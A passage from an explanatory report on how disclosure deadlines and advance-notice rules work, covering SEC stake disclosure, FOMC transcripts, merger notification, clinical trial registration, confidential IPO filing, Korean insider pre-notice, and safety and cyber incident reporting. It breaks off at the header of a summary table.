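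SEC staff later looked at purchases directly in *Supplemental data and analysis on certain economic effects of proposed amendments* (2023), using 2,371 disclosures from 2011 to 2021 that were filed on time and seemed likely to involve activists. About two thirds of the investors had finished buying by the fifth calendar day after crossing the threshold, or the next business day if that day fell on a weekend or holiday. By then, 98% had acquired at least three quarters of their eventual stake.

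Only about four campaigns a year involved an investor who bought a quarter or more of the stake after that point. The staff estimated that if a five-day deadline had made all four investors abandon their plans, shareholders would have missed out on gains of about $810 million a year. The actual loss would probably have been smaller, since the investors could have bought faster or settled for smaller stakes.

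Sellers can also lose to other traders who have found out about the stake. *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* identifies institutions that appear to have known about activists' disclosures in advance. An activist may have good reason to tell them, because friendly shareholders can provide votes in a fight with the managers. *Trading Ahead of Barbarians’ Arrival at the Gate* (2024) finds that company insiders also detect the activist's buying and keep their shares until the news comes out. A shorter disclosure window would give both groups less time to profit at the expense of people who don't know.

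The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), adopted in October 2023, set a deadline of five business days. Commissioner Hester Peirce refused to support the rule. Her statement, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Commissioner Peirce Declines to Support Final Rules on Beneficial Ownership* (2023), argued that the SEC had little evidence that many people trade on advance knowledge of a stake, and that those who do arguably help prices adjust.

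The new deadline took effect on 5 February 2024, according to the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. It cut the time allowed by less than half, because the old ten-day limit included weekends and the new five-day limit counts only business days. An investor who crossed the threshold on Monday 4 March 2024 had until Monday 11 March to file, instead of Thursday 14 March under the old rule. The SEC staff's estimates probably exaggerate the effect of the final rule, because they were based on a limit of five calendar days.

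All these figures are forecasts based on purchases made under the old deadline. If they are right, activists' stakes should have shrunk only slightly since February 2024, and the number of campaigns should have changed little. A clear fall in either would support the critics, though takeover defences and market conditions also affect both. Getting investors to file on time might also matter more than the three days that the SEC cut from the deadline. SEC staff found that 11% of likely activist disclosures between 2011 and 2021 missed the old deadline, as did 34% of disclosures that mostly concerned mergers, share awards and other private transfers.

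### Central bankers whose words appear five years later

Activists and insiders gain from a few days' delay because the information soon loses its value. Reputations can last much longer, so people may change what they say even if it will only be disclosed far in the future. The US Federal Reserve provided a test of this when it began publishing transcripts of its interest-rate meetings.

Staff had recorded Federal Open Market Committee meetings for years to help them write the minutes, and committee members generally believed that no verbatim record survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that transcripts existed. The committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Because members had not expected publication, the transcripts of earlier meetings give researchers an unusually candid record of how they behaved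 before the change.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals. This fits Prat's model, in which experts conform when others can see their choices. But the Federal Reserve also began announcing its rate decisions immediately in February 1994, and the economy was changing, so simply comparing meetings before and after 1993 may overstate the transcripts' effect.

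Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) addressed part of this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing how newer and experienced members changed after 1993. They reasoned that newer members had more of a reputation to build and should therefore respond more strongly to publication, whereas changes in the economy would affect both groups. They used software to identify the topics each member raised.

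Hansen and colleagues found that after the change, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures when members took turns describing the economy, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. When the committee then debated interest rates, newer members took less part and stayed closer to what others were saying. The researchers also measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced later discussion. Newer members became more influential, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

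The overall verdict is less certain than the two separate effects, because influence over a discussion does not necessarily lead to a better decision on interest rates. Both effects appeared even though nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years. In the earlier model of a candidate and a donor, this would mean that a late disclosure still causes a substantial part of the loss, at least for people who expect to have careers after it.

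If Prat's model is right, the delay may have limited conformity, because the results of an interest-rate decision are usually clear within five years. The events of 1993 cannot confirm this. The committee went straight from expecting no publication to expecting it after five years, so nobody knows how its members would have spoken under a shorter delay, such as five weeks.

### Banks named for taking emergency loans

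Prompt publication can do more damage when the information is about someone asking for help. In early 1932, during the Great Depression, the US government created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to struggling banks, at first in secret. That August, after Congress required regular reports on the loans, the House of Representatives began releasing the names of borrowers, and newspapers printed them.

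Depositors had good reason to treat a bank's name on the list as a warning, because deposits were uninsured and customers who withdrew early were safer than those who waited. The lists were incomplete, so Anbil (2018), in *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, could compare banks that appeared on them with banks that did not. The named banks lost about 5% to 7% more of their deposits.

A loan meant to help a bank survive could therefore set off withdrawals. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that publication made banks afraid to borrow from the Corporation. Anbil's figures show why banks might have been afraid, but the figures measure how depositors reacted to the named banks, not how many other banks decided against applying.

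The lists gave individual depositors accurate information before they chose where to keep their money, as advance disclosure is supposed to do. But a bank that knows borrowers' names will be published can avoid disclosure by not asking for a loan, which keeps its weakness hidden from both the government and the public. Supporters of donation disclosure laws hope candidates will refuse embarrassing donations, but refusing an emergency loan may only make a failing bank fail sooner.

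The US Federal Reserve knows immediately which banks borrow from its main emergency lending facility, but under the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 it publishes their names only after about two years. By then, depositors can learn little from the names about whether a bank is safe today, but researchers and legislators can still check who received public support and on what terms.

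## Rules that require notice before the act

Most of the deadlines discussed so far let people act first and report later. Some laws instead bar companies from merging, or executives from selling a large block of shares, until they have filed a notice and waited. The evidence is strongest for mergers, because in 2001 the United States stopped requiring notice of many smaller deals without changing which mergers were illegal.

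### Mergers and the 2001 exemption

Before 1976, US authorities could challenge a merger that harmed competition, but companies did not have to tell them in advance. Some companies completed doubtful mergers quickly and quietly, then prolonged the court case until it was impractical to separate the businesses. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times.

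Congress responded to these "midnight mergers" with the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, which introduced the merger notices and waiting periods described earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), the Act is meant to let the authorities decide whether to challenge a deal while the companies are still separate.

Both companies send details of their businesses to the FTC and the Department of Justice, and one of the two agencies reviews the deal. That agency can end the waiting period early. If it investigates, it can then drop the case, agree on conditions that protect competition or ask a court to block the merger. The companies may close the deal without the agency's permission when the wait ends, unless a court order stops them, according to the FTC. Companies that break these rules risk a penalty of up to $53,088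 a day, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (2026). A year's delay could therefore bring a penalty of about $19 million.

Deals below a minimum size are exempt. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set that minimum at $133.9 million from 17 February 2026. This updates the $50 million minimum that took effect in February 2001, when Congress raised it from $15 million.

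Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) studied what happened to the deals that no longer required notice. The yearly averages below come from its online appendix (2018).

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| **Newly exempt deals** | | |
| Notices | 1,732 | 5 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 |
| **Larger deals that still required notice** | | |
| Notices | 1,240 | 950 |
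| Mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 286 | 250 |

Before the change, the authorities investigated about one in 13 smaller mergers. Afterwards they investigated about one in 130, while the rate for larger mergers stayed close to one in five. The one-in-130 figure is rough, because Wollmann had only the Department of Justice's count of investigations outside the notice system and doubled it to allow for the FTC, but even a large error would leave a steep fall.

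The authorities could have stopped hearing about these mergers without companies changing their behaviour. To test whether companies responded, Wollmann compared mergers within an industry, which are more likely to harm competition, with other mergers. After 2001, mergers between competitors rose by about 20% relative to other mergers among newly exempt deals, with almost no relative change among deals that still required notice. These results exclude deals worth more than $150 million, which may be too different from small ones for a fair comparison. Wollmann's main estimate, which includes them, is that the exemption led to about 324 more mergers between competitors each year.

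Before 2001, the authorities blocked only about 13 mergers of any size a year, although they forced changes to others, so deals they would have stopped can't account for most of the extra mergers. Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to companies attempting mergers that the prospect of a review would have deterred.

The comparison isolates the effect of advance notice unusually well. The legal test for a harmful merger stayed the same, and the authorities could still challenge an exempt merger before or after it closed. Changes in the economy should have affected larger mergers too. But Congress removed the notice and the waiting period together, so the study can't separate their effects. Requiring notice without a wait might have deterred fewer mergers.

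Stapp accepts that the exemption increased mergers but disputes that the extra mergers were harmful. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, and these codes are often far too broad to show whether companies sell to the same customers. Some of the extra mergers may also have been harmless deals that companies had avoided because a review was expensive or might reach the wrong result. If filing costs were the whole explanation, though, mergers between companies in different industries should have increased as well.

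A later study by Wollmann provides evidence of harm in the kidney dialysis industry. About 4,000 US dialysis clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only about half of these changes required notice, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. When a deal that required notice would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in up to 90% of cases. It almost never did so when the deal was exempt, even if the result was a local monopoly. After exempt deals that greatly reduced competition, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and hospitalisation rose by 4 points from 64%.

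Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger in that period would have brought benefits worth $2.1 billion and cost the authorities $10 million. The estimate leaves out the companies' own filing costs. Dialysis is also a favourable case for wider notice. Patients need treatment several times a week and choose clinics near home, so a company can eliminate local competition by buying a single clinic worth $3 million to $5 million. Other industries may respond differently. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* also associates the 2001 change with a shift towards mergers within industries and towards companies that make repeated acquisitions, but finds sharp differences between goods producers, including manufacturers, and service industries.

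Any threshold also gives companies a reason to keep a deal below it. The law forbids them to manipulate a deal's value to avoid giving notice. Wollmann could not test compliance by looking for a cluster of deals just under $50 million, because buyers and sellers like round numbers. There were 293 deals at exactly $50 million but only seven between $49.85 million and $49.95 million. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* examines the terms of deals more closely and concludes that companies shape them to avoid review. The 2001 figures would not reveal this, since a deal that companies deliberately kept small would look like any other exempt deal.

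### Clinical trials before and after the results

Companies that file a merger notice state what they plan to do. Researchers who register a clinical trial also state in advance how they will judge its success, which makes it harder to change the criteria after seeing the results.

Suppose researchers give patients a useless drug and measure ten unrelated health outcomes. If each outcome has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Researchers who can choose which outcomes to emphasise after seeing the results may then present the drug as a success.

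Researchers enter a clinical trial in a public registry before they enrol patients and name its primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. The largest registry is the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Registration involves no approval or waiting period, but many major medical journals will not publish a trial unless researchers registered it in advance. US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols.

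#### Positive results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

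Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If those researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main result, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos barely changed. Journals might have favoured positive results, but that bias would have worked against the trend. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that the trend came from better routine care, which may have left less room for a new drug to help, or from the institute's closer involvement in designing and running trials. They say they cannot claim that registration caused the change. Because every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every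 later one was registered, their data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around that time.

The study is weaker evidence for registering a trial before it starts. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so many of them were probably under way before the registry opened. Registering a trial after it has started can still stop researchers from switching outcomes if they have not yet seen the results, but they can change their plans before they register.

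The success rate of registered trials also varies with who funds them. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* reports that 55% of industry-funded registered heart trials met their main objective, compared with 25% of the others. Registered trials can therefore still have a good chance of success, and the 8% found by Kaplan and Irvin is probably not typical.

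*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* examined 486 published trials. Among those that tested for a difference, 89% of the unregistered trials reported a favourable result, compared with 64% of the registered ones. But the comparison included only 35 unregistered trials, and researchers who don't register may differ in other ways from those who do.

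In the same study, 64% of trials registered before researchers began measuring the primary outcome reported favourable results, compared with 76% of those registered later or not at all. The difference is in the direction one would expect if early registration prevents researchers from switching outcomes, but it did not meet the study's standard for statistical significance.

#### Early registration and late results

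Many of the same researchers must also report after the act. US law requires sponsors of certain trials to post a summary of the results within 12 months of collecting the final data on the primary outcome. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* notes that regulators could not enforce this duty until a 2016 rule allowed fines. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law does not cover many studies, including the earliest safety trials of new drugs and trials of behavioural treatments.

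*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials at seven universities that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered 64% of them in advance but posted results in a registry for 46%. Results appeared in a registry, journal article or conference paper within two years for 58% of the trials and within five years for 81%.

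The same institutions therefore met the advance standard more often than the later one. The law did not cover every trial, so these are not rates of legal compliance. Registration takes much less work than preparing results, and a researcher who skips it may be unable to publish in a good journal. By the time results are due in the registry, the researcher may already have published an article, or may have a disappointing result and little wish to publish anything. The gap reflects effort and incentives as well as timing, but timing helps make the incentive strong, because journals can insist on registration while researchers still want to publish in them.

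Delays are longer where no law applies. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that sponsors at 30 British universities who posted results on the US registry did so an average of 981 days after a trial ended. In October 2020 another 1,468 of their trials were overdue by international standards, but the study counted only four that US law required to report. The true number was probably higher, because the study used a tracker that did not yet reflect a February 2020 court ruling extending the legal duty to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017.

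### Share offerings that the regulator sees first

A company must also disclose before it first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). It files a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks, and the SEC reviews the statement. The company then presents the offer to large investors in a series of meetings called a road show.

Until 2012, a US company generally had to publish its first filing for an offering. If it then abandoned the offering, its competitors could still read about its research and plans. Companies withdrew about one in five offerings between 1985 and 2000. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 let companies with annual revenue below $1 billion submit a draft to the SEC confidentially. As passed, the Act required them to publish the filing at least 21 days before the road show. Investors would still see it before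 deciding whether to buy, but competitors would not see it if the company withdrew before publishing.

Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO volume*, estimate that the Act led to 21 more IPOs a year, an increase of 25% over the average since 2001. In the two years after the Act, companies small enough to benefit filed 48% more offerings that they later completed than in the two years before, while larger companies filed 7% fewer. IPOs also increased much more in the United States than in five other countries with large stock markets.

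The same Act let small companies disclose less about their accounts and executives' pay. Companies seem to have cared more about when they disclosed than about how much. About 90% used confidential filing, while 13.5% to 53.2% used each provision that reduced reporting and compliance duties. The increase in IPOs was also concentrated among companies with expensive research to protect, especially in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. *Going Public Privately*, a doctoral dissertation, likewise attributes a rise in IPOs to confidential filing and finds no effect from the reduced disclosure. Its estimate of a 54% rise is more than twice that of Dambra and colleagues, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

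About three quarters of the extra IPOs were in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, whose share prices were rising quickly. Dambra and colleagues allowed for this but acknowledge that they may not have done so completely. They were also puzzled to find no similar increase among technology companies, which also have secrets to protect. The Act introduced confidential filing together with permission to sound out large investors before filing publicly, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Hanley, in *Economics of Primary Markets*, calls the early evidence on the Act mixed, because IPO activity later declined even though share prices were high.

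Research by Susan Chaplinsky, summarised in Fortune's *Where the JOBS Act Went Wrong* (2017), found that companies that used the reduced disclosure rules had to sell their shares more cheaply, apparently because investors were wary of what the companies had left out. Confidential filing can affect investors differently, because it delays publication but the company still has to give them the document before they buy.

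CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Reducing Disclosure Mean Fewer Pre-IPO Lawsuits?* (2020) reports that, before an IPO, confidentiality also helps shield companies from lawsuits by people other than shareholders. Some of those lawsuits may be opportunistic attempts to win a quick settlement, but others may concern real harm, and a later publication date protects the company from both kinds.

Sending information to a regulator first can keep companies from avoiding a process altogether, provided the regulator is the one who needs the information at that stage. The banks that borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had no comparable protection once newspapers began printing their names. Telling a regulator first would not have helped the New Hampshire voters who wanted to know who was paying for White Mountain PAC's advertisements, because the voters had to make the decision themselves.

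### South Korea's notice of insider trades

Since 24 July 2024, South Korea has required executives and major shareholders of listed companies to announce large trades in their company's securities at least 30 days in advance. Previously, they had to report only after a trade. The rule resembles Fried's proposal but requires much longer notice.

The plan in the Financial Services Commission's *Ex-ante Disclosure Rule to be Introduced for Insider Transactions* (2022) covered sales of at least 1% of a company's shares in a year or worth at least 5 billion won, then about $3.6 million. Pension funds, banks and venture capital firms are exempt because the regulator considers them unlikely to misuse inside information, according to its *Insider Transactions of Listed Companies Subject to the Prior Disclosure Requirement* (2024).

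The notice must give the purpose of the trade, the expected price and quantity, and the dates. The insider must complete the trade within 30 days of the planned start, and its value may differ from the plan by up to 30%. Someone who announces a sale of 10 billion won can sell between 7 billion and 13 billion. According to Asia Business Daily's *Executives of Listed Companies Must Disclose Large Stock Transactions*, insiders may withdraw a plan only for reasons such as bankruptcy or the prospect of excessive losses in a volatile market, and those who break the rules face fines of up to 2 billion won.

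Without limits on withdrawal, an insider might announce a sale every month and go through with it only when bad news was coming. According to the law firm guide published by Legal 500, insiders also cannot file a new plan until they have completed the previous one, which prevents them from keeping several plans open and choosing the most profitable. The 30% allowance still leaves insiders some room to use private information, since they can sell more than planned after learning bad news and less after learning good news.

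The clearest early response was a rush to sell before the rule began. Additional share sales in South Korea reached $5.4 billion in the early months of 2024, more than 20 times the total a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Korean Block Trades Gather Pace Before Disclosure Rules Tighten*. An analyst expected the pace to increase as the end of July approached. ION Analytics' *South Korean block deals hit record high in 1Q* also links the surge to the coming rule. Market conditions may explain part of the increase, and sales in 2023 were low, but sellers had a strong reason to hurry. Parliament approved the change in December 2023, giving them more than seven months to sell under the old rule.

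Start-ups complained soon after the rule took effect. Asia Business Daily's *Startups Angry Over the 'Stock Fraud Prevention Act'* reports fears that announcing a sale would push the price down and that founders would become reluctant to list their companies if they could not easily sell their shares. The rule is partly meant to cause such a fall by letting other investors react before the insider sells. The fall becomes a problem when an executive is selling to buy a house or pay a tax bill and investors mistake the sale for a warning. The people complaining had an interest in weakening the rule, and they were describing what might happen, not measured effects.

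An insider could try to avoid giving notice by splitting a large sale into small ones. South Korea adds an insider's trades together when deciding whether they exceed the threshold, according to Asia Business Daily's *Preventing 'Muk-Twi Controversy' Among Executives of Listed Companies*. This makes it harder to avoid notice by splitting sales within the period the authorities count, but an insider could still spread them over a longer one.

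There seems to be little published evidence on whether insiders have kept sales below the threshold to avoid giving notice, or on whether their profits have fallen. Researchers could look for insiders who repeatedly sell just under the threshold. They could also compare how far share prices fall after large sales, which now require advance notice, with how far they fall after smaller ones, which insiders still report only afterwards. If Lenkey's model is right and advance notice makes insiders trade less aggressively on private information, the losses avoided by large sellers should have shrunk since 2024, while those avoided by small sellers should have changed much less.

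## How punctually safety incidents are reported

Rules on safety incidents require a report soon after the incident. Records from medicine, transport and cybersecurity give some idea of how often firms meet these deadlines, though the firm usually supplies the date from which the deadline runs.

### Serious reactions to drugs

A US drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of receiving a report that a patient may have had a serious and unexpected reaction to one of its medicines. Most patients and doctors who report a reaction tell the company rather than the FDA, which received only about 30,000 of some 640,000 reports directly in 2013. The FDA relies on these reports when deciding whether to require a warning, restrict a drug or ban it.

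Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic studied 1.6 million reports that companies sent to the FDA between 2004 and 2014. Companies sent 90% of them on time, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015). About 12% of death reports were late, compared with about 9% of other reports, and almost 6% took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of other reports. According to BioPharma Dive, 40,500 late reports involved a death, about a quarter of all late reports.

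Companies have a motive to delay reports of deaths, which do the most damage to a drug's reputation. They may also make more enquiries when a patient has died, which might explain a delay of a few weeks but is a poor explanation for one of more than three months. A researcher at Tufts University told BioPharma Dive that speed should not come before accuracy, but the FDA asks companies only to forward what they have received, without judging whether the drug was the cause, and they can send further findings later. Marinovic concluded that either the rules were unreasonable or the FDA enforced them weakly. Weak enforcement seems more likely, since companies met the deadline nine times in ten.

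More than 10% of reports are probably late, because a company can record a later date of receipt or classify a reaction as not serious so that the 15-day deadline does not apply. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices. Companies that backdated share options exploited a similar weakness.

### Medical devices

A medical device manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health. The FDA's database does not show which reports fell under the shorter deadline, so researchers can check only the longer one.

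Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4.4 million reports that 3,028 manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 71% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had a missing or invalid date.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* announced that manufacturers had failed to submit over 1.2 million reports by the deadline, but this figure combines about 600,000 reports that were certainly late with about 685,000 that cannot be dated. Among reports with valid dates, 84% were on time. It would be too generous to assume that the undated reports were equally punctual, since leaving out the date makes it impossible to check whether a manufacturer met the deadline.

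The figures by type of event show the opposite pattern from drugs:

| Event reported | Number of reports | Certainly late | Share certainly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14% |

Device manufacturers may give priority to reporting deaths. But MedTech Dive notes that reports often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. If the manufacturers that label deaths correctly are also the more careful ones, the 7% figure makes manufacturers look more punctual than they are. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

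More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices. MedTech Dive lists Becton Dickinson (BD), Medtronic, Dentsply, Abbott and Boston Scientific among the companies with the most late reports, and infusion pumps, glucose monitors and insulin pumps among the devices. These are counts, so they partly reflect how many devices each company sells. Still, the concentration suggests that most manufacturers can meet a 30-day deadline, and that the FDA could prevent many late reports by focusing on a few companies. Everhart and colleagues recommend warning letters, follow-up enforcement and a requirement that manufacturers state the date they learned of the event.

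But BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a search of old service records, not from customer complaints it had held back. After an FDA inspection in March 2020, it went through 2 million records dating from 2018 and reported the events it found. If that is right, BD's record looks bad partly because it searched. A company that avoided such a search would have fewer late reports and look more punctual, although the FDA would know less about its devices.

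### Crashes involving automated driving

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The requirement covers systems that drive the car themselves and driver-assistance systems that need a human to stay attentive.

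NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets an unusually broad trigger for reporting crashes. A company has "notice" when it receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, that a reportable crash has allegedly happened, even if it has not verified the claim. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and that waiting for verification would delay them. A company cannot postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate, as it might if the deadline began only once the company reached its own conclusion.

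According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, companies used to have one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, and had to update the report on the tenth day. Since 16 June 2025 they have had five calendar days for the first report. NHTSA later refused an industry request to make that five business days, pointing out that companies can report early to avoid a weekend and add details afterwards.

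Between May and July 2025, NHTSA extended its deadline for reporting fatal crashes, so a report filed on the fourth day would have been late in May but on time in July. Any comparison of punctuality before and after the change would therefore show an improvement even if no company reported sooner. NHTSA does not seem to have published the share of reports that arrive on time, so the main evidence on lateness is its inquiry into Tesla.

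#### The inquiry into Tesla

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of them in a single batch and others gradually, according to the opening notice from NHTSA (2025). Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

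A fault of this kind can make it unclear when Tesla had notice. If a car failed to transmit its crash data and nobody else told the company, the deadline might not have started, and a report filed six months after the crash could still be on time. Tesla might also argue that the deadline had not started if the data had reached its computers but no employee had looked at them. But the order counts information from any internal source in any form, which gives NHTSA a strong argument that Tesla had notice once the data arrived.

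In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA lists more than 100 reports and asks Tesla for the date it first had notice of each crash. For reports that Tesla attributed to an "internal data process review", NHTSA asks what employees did to discover the crash and when the first of them learned of it. It also requests a history of system outages and details of the vehicle parts that may have failed to send data.

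The penalty can reach $27,874 per violation for each day of delay, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report 180 days late could in principle bring a penalty of about $5 million. Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to answer the letter. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome, so it is unclear how many of the reports were legally late.

Tesla's delays affect most of the public record on driver-assistance crashes, because the company files about 85% of the reports, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Its cars probably also drive more miles with such systems switched on, so that share does not show that they are more dangerous. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the description of what happened in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information, while General Motors, Ford,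 Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. The public may therefore learn little even from a punctual report, although NHTSA can read the full version.

### Cyber incidents and the choice of trigger

The SEC chose a much narrower trigger for cyber incidents. A listed company must disclose an incident only if it concludes that the incident is material, and it then has four business days to do so. The filing is meant for investors, who have little use for news of every minor intrusion. As the law firm Debevoise (2024) explains, the SEC also recognised that a company usually can't judge its importance on the day it discovers the attack.

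Under this design, the deadline does not cover the time a company takes to decide whether an attack is material. Suppose a company discovers an attack on Monday 2 March 2026 and decides on 16 March that it is material. A filing on Friday 20 March meets the deadline, though investors have waited 18 days since the discovery. The company breaks the rule only if the two weeks it took to decide were an unreasonable delay, which is much harder to prove than a missed date.

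Most companies that filed under the rule did so quickly. *Cyber Disclosure* (Ervine, 2025) summarises Debevoise's analysis of the 26 companies that had reported an incident as material by February 2025. The median time from detection to disclosure was 4.5 business days and the average was 7.88, so a few companies took much longer than the rest. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, which would have met even a stricter rule that ran from that date. *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports a separate analysis by the law firm Paul Hastings of 75 filings by 48 companies up to October 2024. Of these filings, 32% came within four days of discovery and another 46% within five to eight days.

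These figures leave out companies that discovered an attack, decided it was not material and never filed. They also include companies that filed before deciding whether an attack was material. Only seven of the 26 companies identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so in an amendment, according to Debevoise (2025). Many companies seem to have reported early to be safe.

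In May 2024 Gerding asked companies to stop using the form's mandatory heading, Item 1.05, for incidents they had not found to be material. They could report these under a voluntary heading, Item 8.01, so that investors would not mistake a minor incident for a serious one. Companies responded quickly. Six had used the voluntary heading in 2024 before the statement, and 28 used it afterwards. By May 2026, 29 companies had filed under the mandatory heading and 50 under the voluntary one, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), citing Debevoise. Most of the incidents that companies first reported voluntarily were never found to be material.

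Some of those 50 companies may have told investors sooner than the law required. Others may have used the voluntary heading because it let them publish the news without calling the incident material. Readers cannot tell from the filings which reason applied. In either case, the four-day deadline never started for companies that used only the voluntary heading, so they could not miss it.

Trade associations object to the rule for a different reason. According to freewritings.law, they argue that the four-business-day deadline forces companies to disclose attacks that are still under way, which takes staff away from stopping them. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) collects comments on a petition to rescind the requirement. The rule already lets a company ask the US Attorney General to approve a delay, but about a year after the rule took effect, Hunton found only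 one company that had disclosed such a request. Few attacks may qualify, or companies may not disclose their requests.

#### European deadlines that start at awareness

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to tell the national regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Organisations may send details in stages, and must explain why if they report late. In the example above, if staff had confirmed on the morning of 2 March that attackers had taken European customers' data, the company would have had to tell the regulator by the morning of 5 March, 15 days before the SEC deadline.

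European regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been affected, so it may investigate briefly before that point. Regulators and organisations can still disagree about the date. Twitter's US company had identified a reportable breach by 3 January 2019. Its Irish company, which was legally responsible for the data, learned of the breach only on 7 January and told the Irish regulator the next day. The regulator decided that the Irish company should have been aware by 3 January and fined it €450,000.

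The travel site Booking.com learned of a breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February, 22 days late. The Dutch regulator fined it €475,000 for the delay. There seems to be no EU-wide figure for the share of breaches reported on time, and fines cover only the cases that a regulator chose to pursue.

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The 24-hour and 72-hour periods start when the manufacturer learns of an actual attack, and it may not learn of one until a customer or an outside researcher reports it. The duty is too new for anyone to have measured compliance.

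The United States has planned a comparable duty for operators of critical infrastructure since 2022. They would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until autumn 2025, 18 months after it published its proposal in 2024, to issue the final rule, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA missed that deadline. It held more public meetings in June 2026 and aimed to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still not final on 4 September, when Fein, Skeath and Leslie wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that it might be taking shape.

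The rules differ at least as much in what starts the deadline as in how long it lasts:

| What firms must report | What starts the deadline | Time allowed | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
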